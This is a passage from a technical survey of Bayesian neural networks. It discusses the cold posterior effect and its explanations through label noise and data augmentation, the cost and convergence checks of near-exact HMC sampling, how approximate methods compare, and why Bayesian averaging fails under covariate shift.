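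Their main test used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They sampled with a minibatch Langevin method for 1,500 epochs and kept 27 networks. At $T = 1$ the averaged prediction was 88.2% accurate, with a cross-entropy of 0.358. A single network trained in the ordinary way for 200 epochs was 92.2% accurate. Lowering the temperature below about $T = 0.1$ substantially improved the ensemble's accuracy and cross-entropy, and also improved its calibration. At $T = 10^{-4}$ the ensemble beat the single network. A text classifier for film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. This pattern is called the **cold posterior effect**.

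Earlier researchers had cooled their posteriors with little comment. Wenzel and colleagues list four sampling papers that used temperatures below 1, and in two of them the cooling began as an implementation mistake. Researchers using variational inference often multiply the penalty for departing from the prior by a factor $\lambda$ below 1, which the paper shows is equivalent to raising only the likelihood to the power $1/\lambda$. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

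They also checked whether their setup had caused the effect. The best temperature stayed below 1 for batch sizes from 32 to 256, and changing the variance of the Gaussian prior did not raise it to 1. That prior did look odd, since a typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. For small networks with data generated from the prior, where the theorem applies, their sampler and HMC both performed best at $T = 1$. So cooling does not always help, and the sampler did not create the effect, at least for these small networks.

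Wenzel and colleagues reported the most telling check in an appendix. ResNet-20 normally trains on randomly flipped and shifted images, and it uses batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. Neither practice fits the definition of a likelihood. With both removed, accuracy was 87.1% at $T = 1$ and 87.8% at $T = 0.019$, and the cross-entropies were 0.392 and 0.393. Wenzel and colleagues called this slightly inconclusive and did not think the two practices explained the effect. But removing them had shrunk the accuracy gap from more than four points to 0.7, and later work followed up on the result.

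### What a label is worth

In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) trace the effect to assumptions about label noise. In regression, the modeller sets the noise level directly through the variance of a Gaussian. A standard classifier has no such setting, so the paper works out what noise level it assumes by default, using the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over vectors of class probabilities whose parameters behave like counts.

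Start with a uniform distribution over the probabilities of $C$ classes, which is a count of 1 for each. Seeing one label raises the count for that class to 2, so its expected probability is $2/(C+1)$. With 100 classes, a model that has just seen the correct label for an image gives that label a probability of only 2%. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ makes the label count $1/T$ times:

$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T},$$

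which is 50.5% for 100 classes at $T = 0.01$. The calculation treats each image separately. A real network's prior ties the images together, so its confidence can be higher or lower than this. Still, benchmark labels are nearly free of noise, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that a cold posterior states that belief more honestly than $T = 1$ does.

If so, it should be possible to express the belief without cooling. They did this with a "noisy Dirichlet" model, which starts each class at a small count $\alpha$ instead of 1. With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, one label gives a confidence of $1.01/2 = 50.5\%$, the same as before. The change works like a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, whichever class is predicted. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the standard likelihood needed $T = 10^{-3}$ for its best accuracy. The noisy Dirichlet model's accuracy was close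 to its best at $T = 1$ and roughly flat across temperatures.

### Counting augmented images

Random flips and crops make the problem worse. A minibatch sampler applies one random transformation $t_j$, out of $K$ possible ones, each time it uses an image. Averaged over these choices, the gradient it follows belongs to the distribution

$$p(\theta)\prod_{i}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i\,|\,t_j(x_i),\theta\big)^{1/K}.$$

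Each of the $K$ augmented versions of an image counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this is a warm posterior on the enlarged dataset, with likelihood temperature $K$, and that setting $T = 1/K$ makes each version count as a full observation. When they varied the augmentation, flips ($K = 2$) gave the best test loss at $T = 1$, random crops ($K$ around 100) did best at $T$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and AugMix, a very diverse policy, needed $T = 10^{-4}$ or lower. Consistent with this, *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reports that a ResNet-20 fits even its own training images poorly at $T = 1$ and improves as the temperature falls.

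Full weight is too much, however, because a flipped otter is not a new otter. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate the right weight in a simple case. The task is to estimate a mean from observations with variance $\sigma^2$, after making $B$ copies of each observation and adding independent noise of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ to each copy. Copies of the same observation share its error. If the analyst treats them as independent, the likelihood needs a temperature of

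$$T^* = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2 + B\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma^2},$$

and with it the tempered posterior matches the correct one exactly. This is never below 1, so the correction here is to warm the posterior, which seems to contradict the experiments. The difference lies in the starting point. Bachmann and colleagues' formula begins with every copy at full weight, whereas the usual sampler begins with every copy at weight $1/B$. Relative to the usual sampler the right temperature is $T^*/B$, which is never above 1. With $\sigma^2 = \sigma_\eta^2 = 1$ and 100 copies, $T^*$ is 50.5, so the 100 copies are worth about two independent ones and the usual sampler should run at $T = 0.505$.

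The result also predicts that a network whose output hardly changes under the transformations should need less cooling, because the copies then add almost no information. Bachmann and colleagues built networks with different degrees of invariance and found that the best temperature varied as predicted.

Together these results explain a large part of the cold posterior effect as a fault in the model. With data augmentation, the distribution that cold posteriors outperformed was not the posterior of any explicitly specified model.

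### What the accounting leaves unexplained

Some of the effect remains even with a valid likelihood for augmented images. Kapoor and colleagues describe work by Nabarro and others, who used a likelihood that averages the network's outputs over all transformations of an image and still found that cooling helped. Others have produced the effect by shrinking the dataset. Aitchison's explanation is data curation. If curators keep only images on which $H$ labellers agree, the probability of a recorded label is $p(y|x)^H$, which is a likelihood at temperature $1/H$. The effect can even appear with exact inference in Gaussian process regression, when the analyst gets the noise level wrong. A single cause seems unlikely to explain all these results.

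The effect appears in reinforcement learning as well as in image tasks. *Priors Matter* (2025) uses a Bayesian neural network to estimate the future reward of each action in a game. Across five temperatures, with 50 random seeds per setting, colder posteriors were associated with better play.

Researchers also disagree about whether cold posteriors are Bayesian. Wenzel and colleagues say they depart sharply from the Bayesian approach, and reject the idea that a simple change of likelihood always turns one into an ordinary posterior. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), by contrast, argues that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior under a new combination of likelihood and prior. Kapoor and colleagues argue similarly, interpreting $1/T$ as the number of times each label was observed. On this view, the need to cool is a sign that the model is misspecified, and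 a better-specified model should remove that need. In practice, whether cold posteriors count as Bayesian matters less than the fact that the posterior at $T = 1$ is only as good as the model.

The most recent evidence again points to the inference method. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) crossed several approximate methods with four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, training on three image datasets without augmentation. The choice of method made a large difference, while the family of prior made little. Variational inference with independent Gaussians showed a pronounced cold effect, but methods that train a group of interacting networks were much less sensitive to temperature. The study involved little tuning, fixed the scale of each prior, and included no near-exact sampler, so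 it can't show how the true posterior would have behaved. It does show that a cold effect measured with an approximate method may come from the method.

### An error with no known direction

Variational inference underestimates uncertainty in the individual weights, but Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Odgers and others that it can overestimate the variance of the predictions, an error that cooling partly corrects.

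The ridge-shaped Gaussian from Neal's HMC example shows how both can happen at once. Treat its two variables, with their correlation of 0.95, as weights. The best independent Gaussians give each a variance of 0.0975 instead of 1. Let the model predict $x_1\theta_1 + x_2\theta_2$:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Exact variance | Independent Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.9 | 0.195 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.195 |

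The approximation makes the variance twenty times too small for one input and about twice too large for the other. In a linear model, the ridge is narrow along (1, −1) because the training inputs mostly lie in that direction. The approximation therefore overestimates uncertainty near the data and greatly underestimates it away from the data, so no single correction factor fixes both errors.

So the direction of the error can change from input to input, which supports the second premise. But someone who cares only about inputs like those in a labelled test set can measure a fast approximate method's performance there, and doesn't need to know how far the method is from the exact posterior. The unknown error matters for unfamiliar inputs, where there are no labels to check against and people most want an uncertainty estimate.

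A sampler's error can also be unknown. Wenzel and colleagues ran their text classifier at $T = 1$ with and without two refinements, scaling the steps for each layer and periodically shrinking them. Accuracy was 82.0% with both refinements and 50.0%, chance level for two classes, with neither. Both runs had the same target distribution and differed only in the quality of the simulation. They detected the failure by checking the sampler's artificial momentum, whose exact distribution is known. In the bad run, only 38% of the readings fell inside a range that should contain 99% of them. On CIFAR-10, omitting both refinements lowered accuracy by only about 1.3 points, so good predictions don't imply good sampling.

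### What extra computation buys

The third premise holds for HMC with its accept/reject test, but not strictly for the sampler in the cold-posterior experiments, which skips the test to save computation and so has some discretisation bias.

A more basic difficulty is that computation only removes the distance to the exact posterior. Wenzel and colleagues estimated how much of their poor result at $T = 1$ came from having only 27 networks. The expected loss of an ensemble of $S$ samples behaves like

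$$C(S) \approx C(\infty) + \frac{a_1}{S} + \frac{a_2}{S^2},$$

so they fitted this curve to ensembles of at least 20 networks and read off the limit. Infinitely many samples would have brought the cross-entropy down to 0.341, still worse than the cold ensembles. More sampling would have helped a little, and then it would have converged to the predictions of the wrong model.

### Telling the model's faults from the method's

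The cold-posterior dispute is also the best argument for the fourth premise. A poor prediction can come from the prior, the likelihood or the inference, and you can't tell which from a test score. Errors in two of them can also cancel. If careless counting of augmented images makes the posterior too wide, an approximation that is too narrow may score better than the exact answer. A researcher who then improves the approximation will see the score fall, and may conclude that more accurate inference makes predictions worse.

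Only an accurate sampler can resolve this. In long HMC runs, Izmailov and colleagues found that the same kinds of network needed no cooling when trained without augmentation. That result is evidence against the posterior being bad in itself, and nobody could have obtained it with a method of unknown bias. In the same runs, the accurate posterior predicted poorly on corrupted images, which suggests a fault in the model there.

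A reference posterior is still the right standard for people developing inference methods. For deployment, a method that departs from the reference is a good choice if it predicts better on the inputs that matter.

### Does enough data make averaging needless?

All four premises could hold and the exact posterior could still be pointless, if large datasets leave almost nothing to average over. For simple models this is a theorem. The **Bernstein–von Mises theorem** says that as the number of examples $n$ grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian,

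$$p(\theta|\mathcal{D}) \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\theta,\; \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}(\theta_0)^{-1}\right),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, $\theta_0$ is the true setting and $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, a matrix measuring how sharply one example distinguishes nearby settings. The reason is that the log-likelihood near its peak is roughly $-\frac{n}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\mathcal{I}\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$. This grows with $n$ while the log prior stays fixed, so the prior eventually stops mattering. Epistemic variance falls as $1/n$, and a single fitted model predicts as well as the average.

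Temperature also stops mattering, because a cooled posterior shrinks to the same point. *Priors Matter* cites a proof of this for large samples under several further conditions.

The theorem requires a fixed number of weights, a smooth likelihood, a prior with positive density around $\theta_0$, a single true setting $\theta_0$ and an invertible Fisher matrix. Neural networks violate the last two. For example, if the true function is $2\tanh(x)$, a network with two hidden units, $a_1\tanh(b_1x) + a_2\tanh(b_2x)$, can match it with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and any $a_1 + a_2 = 2$, or with $a_1 = 2$, $b_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0$ and any $b_2$. In the second case, changing $b_2$ doesn't affect the output, so the Fisher matrix has a row of zeros and no inverse. More data narrow the posterior around this set of equivalent settings, but only the prior limits its spread along the set.

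That spread is harmless in itself, since every setting in the set makes the same predictions. Redundancies in ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, behave similarly. But the spread invalidates the classical rate at which loss falls with more data. In Watanabe's singular learning theory, which handles such models, the expected excess loss of Bayesian prediction falls as $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A regular model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. For a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights and CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, this gives an excess loss of 117 per image, while guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The classical formula therefore doesn't describe networks of this size, and nobody has a general way to compute the right $\lambda$ for deep networks.

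In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Rosso, Rossi and colleagues trained image networks on growing subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small-image version of ImageNet. They estimated epistemic entropy on a fixed test set, using MC dropout, deep ensembles, variational inference and MCMC over the first layer or two. In most settings it fell as a power of the dataset size, $N^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ negative, and the exponent changed with the architecture, the method and even the learning-rate schedule. But epistemic uncertainty rose with more data under a training method that seeks flat minima, and it stayed flat throughout fine-tuning for a pre-trained language model.

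They conclude that "so much data" is typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. The power laws make this plausible, because the slower uncertainty decays, the more data it takes to reduce it. A tenfold reduction takes ten times the data if uncertainty falls as $1/N$, but a hundred times if it falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The measurements of large networks all come from approximate methods, though, so the exponents reflect those methods as much as the posterior. The one experiment with HMC over all the weights used a tiny network on a two-dimensional toy problem, with up to a million points. There the power law fitted on small datasets did predict the uncertainty on large ones. So the study is good evidence that having a lot of data is not enough reason to dismiss averaging, but weak evidence about how much an *exact* average would add.

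Disagreement between networks also misses any error they all share. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, therefore argue that Rosso and colleagues measured only the part of epistemic uncertainty that appears as disagreement. They split a language model's avoidable loss into the part that an ensemble recovers by pooling its members' predictions and the part that remains. For one family of models trained from different random seeds, their fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the recoverable part by about 31% and the remainder by about 42%, so pooling recovers a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger. In their character-level models, disagreement barely changed once the training data exceeded a moderate amount.

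An exact posterior has the same limitation. If no network of the chosen architecture can represent the true function, the posterior can still concentrate around the best available approximation. Its samples will then make nearly the same predictions, so their epistemic entropy will be close to zero even on inputs that all of them get wrong.

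## What near-exact sampling cost and what it found

Judging approximate methods against the exact posterior requires samples that come close to it. Before 2021, attempts to run full-batch HMC on neural networks mostly used small networks and no more than about 100 leapfrog steps per proposal. Izmailov and three colleagues used tens of thousands of steps on a standard benchmark network, deliberately ignoring whether others would have the computing resources to repeat the run. Matt Hoffman, one of the three, later described the run as a science experiment in the thread *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* on the Stan statistics software forum, and said that anyone who just wants good benchmark results can get them with far less computing.

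### Sixty-one million epochs

The main test used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, as the cold-posterior experiments had. The network has about 270,000 weights, judging by the count of 271,889 for a two-class version in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026). Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with a scheme that normalises each image separately, and replaced ReLU units with a smooth alternative, which raised the acceptance rate. They used no data augmentation and kept 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, so that each of their 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) could hold exactly 80.

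The length of each trajectory came from the quarter-turn rule: the ideal time is $\pi/2$ for a standard normal target, and so $\pi\sqrt{v}/2$ for a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{v}$. With prior variance $v = 1/5$ and step size $s = 10^{-5}$, the number of leapfrog steps is

$$L = \frac{\pi\sqrt{v}}{2s} = \frac{1.5708 \times 0.4472}{10^{-5}} = 70{,}248.$$

This assumes the posterior is about as wide as the prior, and in the samples most weights did vary about as much as the prior allows. Shorter trajectories also gave worse accuracy and log-likelihood.

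Each step takes one epoch. Each chain ran for 290 iterations, of which the first 50 were burn-in, and there were three chains:

$$3 \times 290 \times 70{,}248 \approx 61.1 \text{ million epochs}.$$

The paper also gives 50 million, which matches the same calculation without the burn-in. One sample took roughly an hour, so a chain needed about twelve days. The text classifier for film reviews was faster to sample. Its prior variance of 1/40 gave 24,836 steps per sample, and each sample took 105 seconds.

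| Method on CIFAR-10 | Epochs | Networks averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 500 | 1 |
| Variational inference | 800 | 50 |
| Deep ensemble | 25,000 | 50 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin, five chains | 50,000 | 4,500 |
| HMC, three chains | 61 million | 720 |

The HMC run cost as much as 122,000 ordinary training runs.

### Why every step needs all the data

A proposal usually passes the accept/reject test only if the simulation has nearly conserved the total energy. Suppose each step estimated the gradient from 80 random images instead, scaled up by 512. The estimate would have a random error in every coordinate, with some variance $\sigma^2$, and each momentum update would add $s^2\sigma^2/2$ per weight to the energy on average. Over a full trajectory with $d \approx 272{,}000$ weights, the energy would rise by

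$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L\,s^2\,d\,\sigma^2 \approx 0.96\,\sigma^2.$$

If the gradients of individual images differed by only 0.001 for a typical weight, scaling the minibatch gradient up to the full dataset would make $\sigma^2$ about 21. The energy would rise by about 20 per trajectory, and the chain would accept roughly one proposal in 600. So minibatches don't reduce the computation HMC needs unless one drops the accept/reject test and tolerates some bias.

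The need for the full dataset still limits samplers. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for sampling in Bayesian deep learning, lists it among the historical obstacles to using samplers on large datasets, along with chains that get stuck in regions of low probability. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) gives it as one reason sequential Monte Carlo is computationally demanding.

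### Why the steps are so short

Izmailov and colleagues tried four step sizes with the trajectory length fixed. Each run had 50 iterations. They skipped the accept/reject test but recorded what the acceptance probability would have been.

| Step size | Steps per proposal | Average acceptance | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 70,248 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 14,050 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
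| $10^{-4}$ | 7,025 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1,405 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

A step five times longer would have cut the computation to a fifth and lowered the log-likelihood by only 0.01. The researchers chose the shortest step for fidelity.

The rates for the longer steps are probably too favourable, and the standard theory suggests why. In a target with $d$ independent, identical coordinates, the simulation error in the energy of each coordinate is of order $s^2$ and can have either sign. Because the leapfrog scheme preserves volume, the average of $e^{-\Delta H}$ is exactly 1, where $\Delta H$ is the change in energy. Expanding the exponential then gives an average $\Delta H$ of half the average of $\Delta H^2$, which is of order $s^4$. For a standard normal target and a quarter-turn trajectory the total over all coordinates is

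$$\overline{\Delta H} = \frac{d\,s^4}{32}, \qquad \text{acceptance} \approx \operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\overline{\Delta H}}\right),$$

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 to 0 as its argument grows. The acceptance formula comes from *Tuning the generalized Hybrid Monte Carlo algorithm*, a paper from lattice physics, the field where HMC began. By this formula, 72% acceptance corresponds to an average energy error of 0.25. A step five times longer multiplies the error by 625, and the chain would accept essentially nothing. The measured rate was 46%. Without the test, a chain drifts to wherever its own simulation errors push it, and there the energy can fall about as often as it rises, so the average acceptance probability stays high. A corrected chain would probably have done worse.

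By the same formula, $s$ has to shrink as $d^{-1/4}$ to keep the acceptance rate constant as the number of weights $d$ grows, so the number of steps grows as $d^{1/4}$. Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010) proved this for independent, identical coordinates in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* and found that the most efficient acceptance rate is 65.1%.

The number of steps grows slowly with the number of coordinates. At 65.1% acceptance, a Gaussian with 272,000 coordinates needs 19 steps for a quarter turn, and one with 30 million needs 61. The network needed 70,248 steps, about 3,700 times as many as the Gaussian of the same size, so its number of weights explains very little of its step count.

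The rest must come from the shape of the posterior. Most weights can vary about as widely as the prior allows, so the trajectory has to be long enough to cover that distance. But the loss changes very sharply along some combinations of weights, and the steepest of these limits the step size for all the others, as the narrow direction of the ridge did in Neal's two-dimensional example.

More data make this worse. The curvature of the total loss grows in proportion to the number of images $N$, so the width of a steep direction shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the prior still sets the trajectory length, the number of steps grows as $\sqrt{N}$. Each step also requires a gradient for every image, so the computation per sample grows roughly as $N^{1.5}$, and doubling the dataset multiplies it by about 2.8.

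### Equivalent copies and mixing

Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that under the usual priors, reordering the units of a layer gives the posterior factorially many modes of identical shape. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) gives about the smallest possible example, a network with two interchangeable weights and two best settings, $(\alpha, -\alpha)$ and $(-\alpha, \alpha)$. These settings are $2\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ apart, so the more the two weights differ, the further a chain must travel to swap them.

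ReLU networks also have a continuous scaling symmetry, because multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) finds that scaling affects the posterior differently from reordering units. Scaling stretches a region of good settings into a long curve, while reordering makes separate copies of the region.

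*Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) lists the consequences for a sampler as low acceptance rates, chains trapped in one mode, and computation wasted on equivalent weight settings. A chain that mixed fully over the weights would visit every equivalent setting equally often. A single layer of 16 channels has $16! \approx 2 \times 10^{13}$ orderings, and the HMC run produced 720 samples, so it could not have mixed fully over the weights.

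A sampler doesn't have to explore every copy of the posterior to predict well, since exploring one copy thoroughly is as good as exploring them all. Rochussen removes the extra copies from the model by fixing selected weights as constants, so that only one ordering of the hidden units remains.

### How near is near-exact?

Izmailov and colleagues computed the convergence diagnostic $\hat R$ for each weight and for each predicted class probability on the test data. For the predictions, 91% of the values on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews were below 1.1. Most weights also had low values, but some had very high ones, up to around 60 on CIFAR-10, so the chains were sampling from different regions of weight space.

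The paper's 1.1 threshold for R-hat is stricter than it looks, because the formula in its appendix omits the usual square root. With three chains of 240 samples, 1.1 on the paper's scale is about 1.04 on the usual scale, and 60 is about 6.7. One participant on the Stan forum objected that 1.1 is too loose, since current advice is 1.01 and the documentation of Stan's R interface suggests 1.05. After conversion, 91% of the image predictions meet the 1.05 threshold, but the paper doesn't show how many meet 1.01.

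The low $\hat R$ values for most weights are less reassuring than those for the predictions. Hoffman pictures the posterior as a shell of finely veined marble, where the prior determines the shell and the thin veins are the settings that fit nearly every training image. If the veins spread evenly through the shell, any one weight looks much as it does under the prior, whichever veins a chain has visited. Chains in entirely different veins can then have the same mean and variance for that weight, so $\hat R$ will be close to 1. He adds that randomly shuffling the units between samples could also make $\hat R$ misleadingly low.

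Because 9% of the image predictions failed, he also concludes that the chains had probably found regions that represent different functions. If reordered copies were the only obstacle, the predictions would look perfect even though the weights looked bad.

Other checks were more favourable. On the film reviews, performance showed no trend with the length of burn-in, and on CIFAR-10 it improved slowly with longer burn-in before levelling off after about 50 iterations. For the same total computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. Three samples from a single chain looked like separate peaks on a plane through weight space. The chain had moved between them, so high-density paths outside that plane must connect them.

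The most useful measure of the remaining error is how closely one chain's predictions match those of the other two. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, one chain and the average of the other two chose the same class 94.0% of the time. The total variation distance between them averaged 0.074 over the images, so they assigned about 7% of the probability to different classes. A method that needs less compute and comes within 0.074 of the reference would be as close to it as the chains are to one another.

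These checks can only reveal disagreement between chains. Izmailov and colleagues accept that every chain could have missed a region holding most of the probability, and Hoffman said he wasn't sure that anyone, including his own team, had ever drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network. "Near-exact" is a fair description of the predictions on familiar images, but it would be wrong to call the weight samples exact.

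### How the cheap methods compare

On clean test data, HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and the film reviews. It also matched or beat the alternatives in nearly every comparison on five small regression problems, where the networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units.

The table compares each method's predictions with those of the HMC reference on clean CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption to the same images at five intensities. Agreement is the share of images on which a method and the reference choose the same class. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

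| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Total variation, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Langevin with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Langevin | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
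| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network (SGD) | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The Langevin rows are for minibatch samplers, the best of which came closest to the reference. Only the single network was further from the reference than variational inference, the method with the most explicit Bayesian derivation. The deep ensemble did much better than variational inference despite having no explicit posterior, but it used about thirty times as much computation.

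Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles beat standard Langevin sampling on total variation for clean images. In their results, however, the ensemble does slightly worse, at 0.115 against 0.110 for Langevin sampling, which is close enough to call the two equal.

Matching the HMC reference more closely did not mean better calibration. The single network was heavily overconfident, while all the other methods were underconfident, meaning their confidence was below their accuracy. Deep ensembles and variational inference were the best calibrated, but they were more confident than HMC. The Langevin samplers matched HMC's confidence better and were underconfident to a similar degree. Someone who only wants calibrated probabilities on familiar images therefore has little reason to prefer the exact posterior.

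The gains were also modest for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where exact uncertainty should help most. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC for recognising CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar was 0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the deep ensemble. For photographs of house numbers, it was 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble. Two purpose-built detectors that don't approximate a posterior scored 0.967 and 0.991 on the house numbers. However, the HMC score used only the averaged confidence in the top class and ignored disagreement between samples, so the experiment doesn't test the epistemic uncertainty that the sampling was supposed to supply.

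### Why the better posterior fails on corrupted images

On corrupted images, HMC did worse than every approximate method that used less compute, and about as badly as one ordinary network. At high corruption, a single network beat the average of 720 HMC samples. The two refined Langevin samplers, which were closer to HMC than the basic one, were also less accurate than it on corrupted images.

In a small experiment on handwritten digits with strong random noise added to the test images, an ordinarily trained network was right almost 60% of the time, but a single HMC sample was right only about 20% of the time. Averaging makes up for the weakness of individual samples on clean images. Under heavy noise it could not close the gap, but lowering the temperature to $10^{-3}$ did.

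Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found the mechanism in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Under covariate shift, test inputs have a different distribution from training inputs, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

Consider the corner pixels of handwritten digits, which are black, with value zero, in every training image. The weight on such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the posterior splits into two factors and the weight keeps its prior distribution:

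$$p(w, \theta_{\text{rest}}\,|\,\mathcal{D}) = p(w)\;p(\theta_{\text{rest}}\,|\,\mathcal{D}).$$

Each posterior sample therefore has a random weight there, while the MAP estimate has a weight of zero because only the regularisation penalty acts on it.

Suppose there are 100 of these dead pixels, their weights have a prior variance of 1/5, and noise with standard deviation 0.5 reaches them at test time. Each hidden unit then receives an extra random input with variance $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 5$, or a standard deviation of 2.2. In a linear model, these inputs would average to zero over the posterior and leave the mean prediction unchanged. A ReLU unit sets negative inputs to zero, so if its other inputs sum to zero, its average output is $2.2/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.9$ instead of the MAP network's zero. Every hidden unit passes an error of this kind to the next layer.

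Dead pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value $x$, the network receives $(w_1 + w_2)x$, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights, and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. Any corruption that makes the two pixels differ makes the output depend on that random difference. In general, if all training inputs satisfy some linear equation, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights stays at the prior. Convolutional layers have the same problem with small patches of the image, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Noise breaks these relations, so it should do the most damage, while rotating or shifting the image should do little, and the experiments confirmed this.

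To test the mechanism directly, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues projected the first-layer weights onto the directions in which the training images vary least. Along these directions, the HMC samples matched the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 least-varying directions badly hurt the Bayesian average but not the MAP network, while noise along the 50 most-varying directions affected both about equally.

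A deep ensemble avoids this weakness because it averages MAP-like networks, and weight decay shrinks each network's weights in the unused directions to near zero. Without weight decay, training would leave those weights at their random starting values, and the ensemble would have a similar weakness.

The problem comes from the prior, so the fix replaces the first layer's prior with $\mathcal{N}(0, a\Sigma + \epsilon I)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $a$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In any direction where the training inputs don't vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the sampled weights are close to zero. With this prior, the Bayesian network became competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted images and on shifts between datasets. The fix was incomplete. For example, the Bayesian model average still did worse than MAP on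 CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and one network for digits needed a further change to the prior.

The earlier study found that the choice of prior hardly matters. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. But these test data resemble the training data, and on such data the weights that training leaves unconstrained have no effect. The prior has the most influence on unfamiliar inputs, so a clean test set can't show whether a prior is good.

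Despite the collapse, HMC's uncertainty estimates were reasonable in some senses. The Gaussian prior allows large weights on always-black pixels, and no training image rules them out, so wide disagreement about an image with bright corners follows correctly from the assumptions. But nobody believes those assumptions. On the corrupted images, HMC's calibration error was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than that of the other methods, but its accuracy and log-likelihood were poor on most of them.

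### The competition and later references

A 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used HMC samples as a public benchmark. According to the rules on *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, entrants had to submit predictions that matched the HMC sampler's as closely as possible. They could use data augmentation, but the HMC reference did not. The competition site of NeurIPS (2021) describes a light track, in which entrants had to use a specified version of AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10. An extended track added medical images and regression problems.

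The list of winners gives first prize to a team from the Japanese research institute RIKEN led by Thomas Möllenhoff, which reported in Team ApproxBayes' *Neurips* (2021) that it had won both tracks. According to *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), there were hundreds of submissions, and every winning entry used an approximation with several modes. That agrees with the earlier finding that an ensemble of separate networks gets closer to the reference than a single Gaussian. The competition rewarded closeness to the HMC samples, though, so an entry would have scored worse for finding a mode that the HMC chains missed.

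Reference results since then have mostly been smaller or narrower. *Exact Global MCMC with Denoising Diffusion* (2026) tested a neural network with 550 weights. Its reference came from parallel tempering, which runs chains at several temperatures and swaps their states to help the colder chains move between modes. An ordinary local sampler covered the posterior easily, so the example is a weak test of mixing between modes. *From Global to Local* (2025) supplies a known answer only for the region around a minimum, which allows tests of minibatch samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters.

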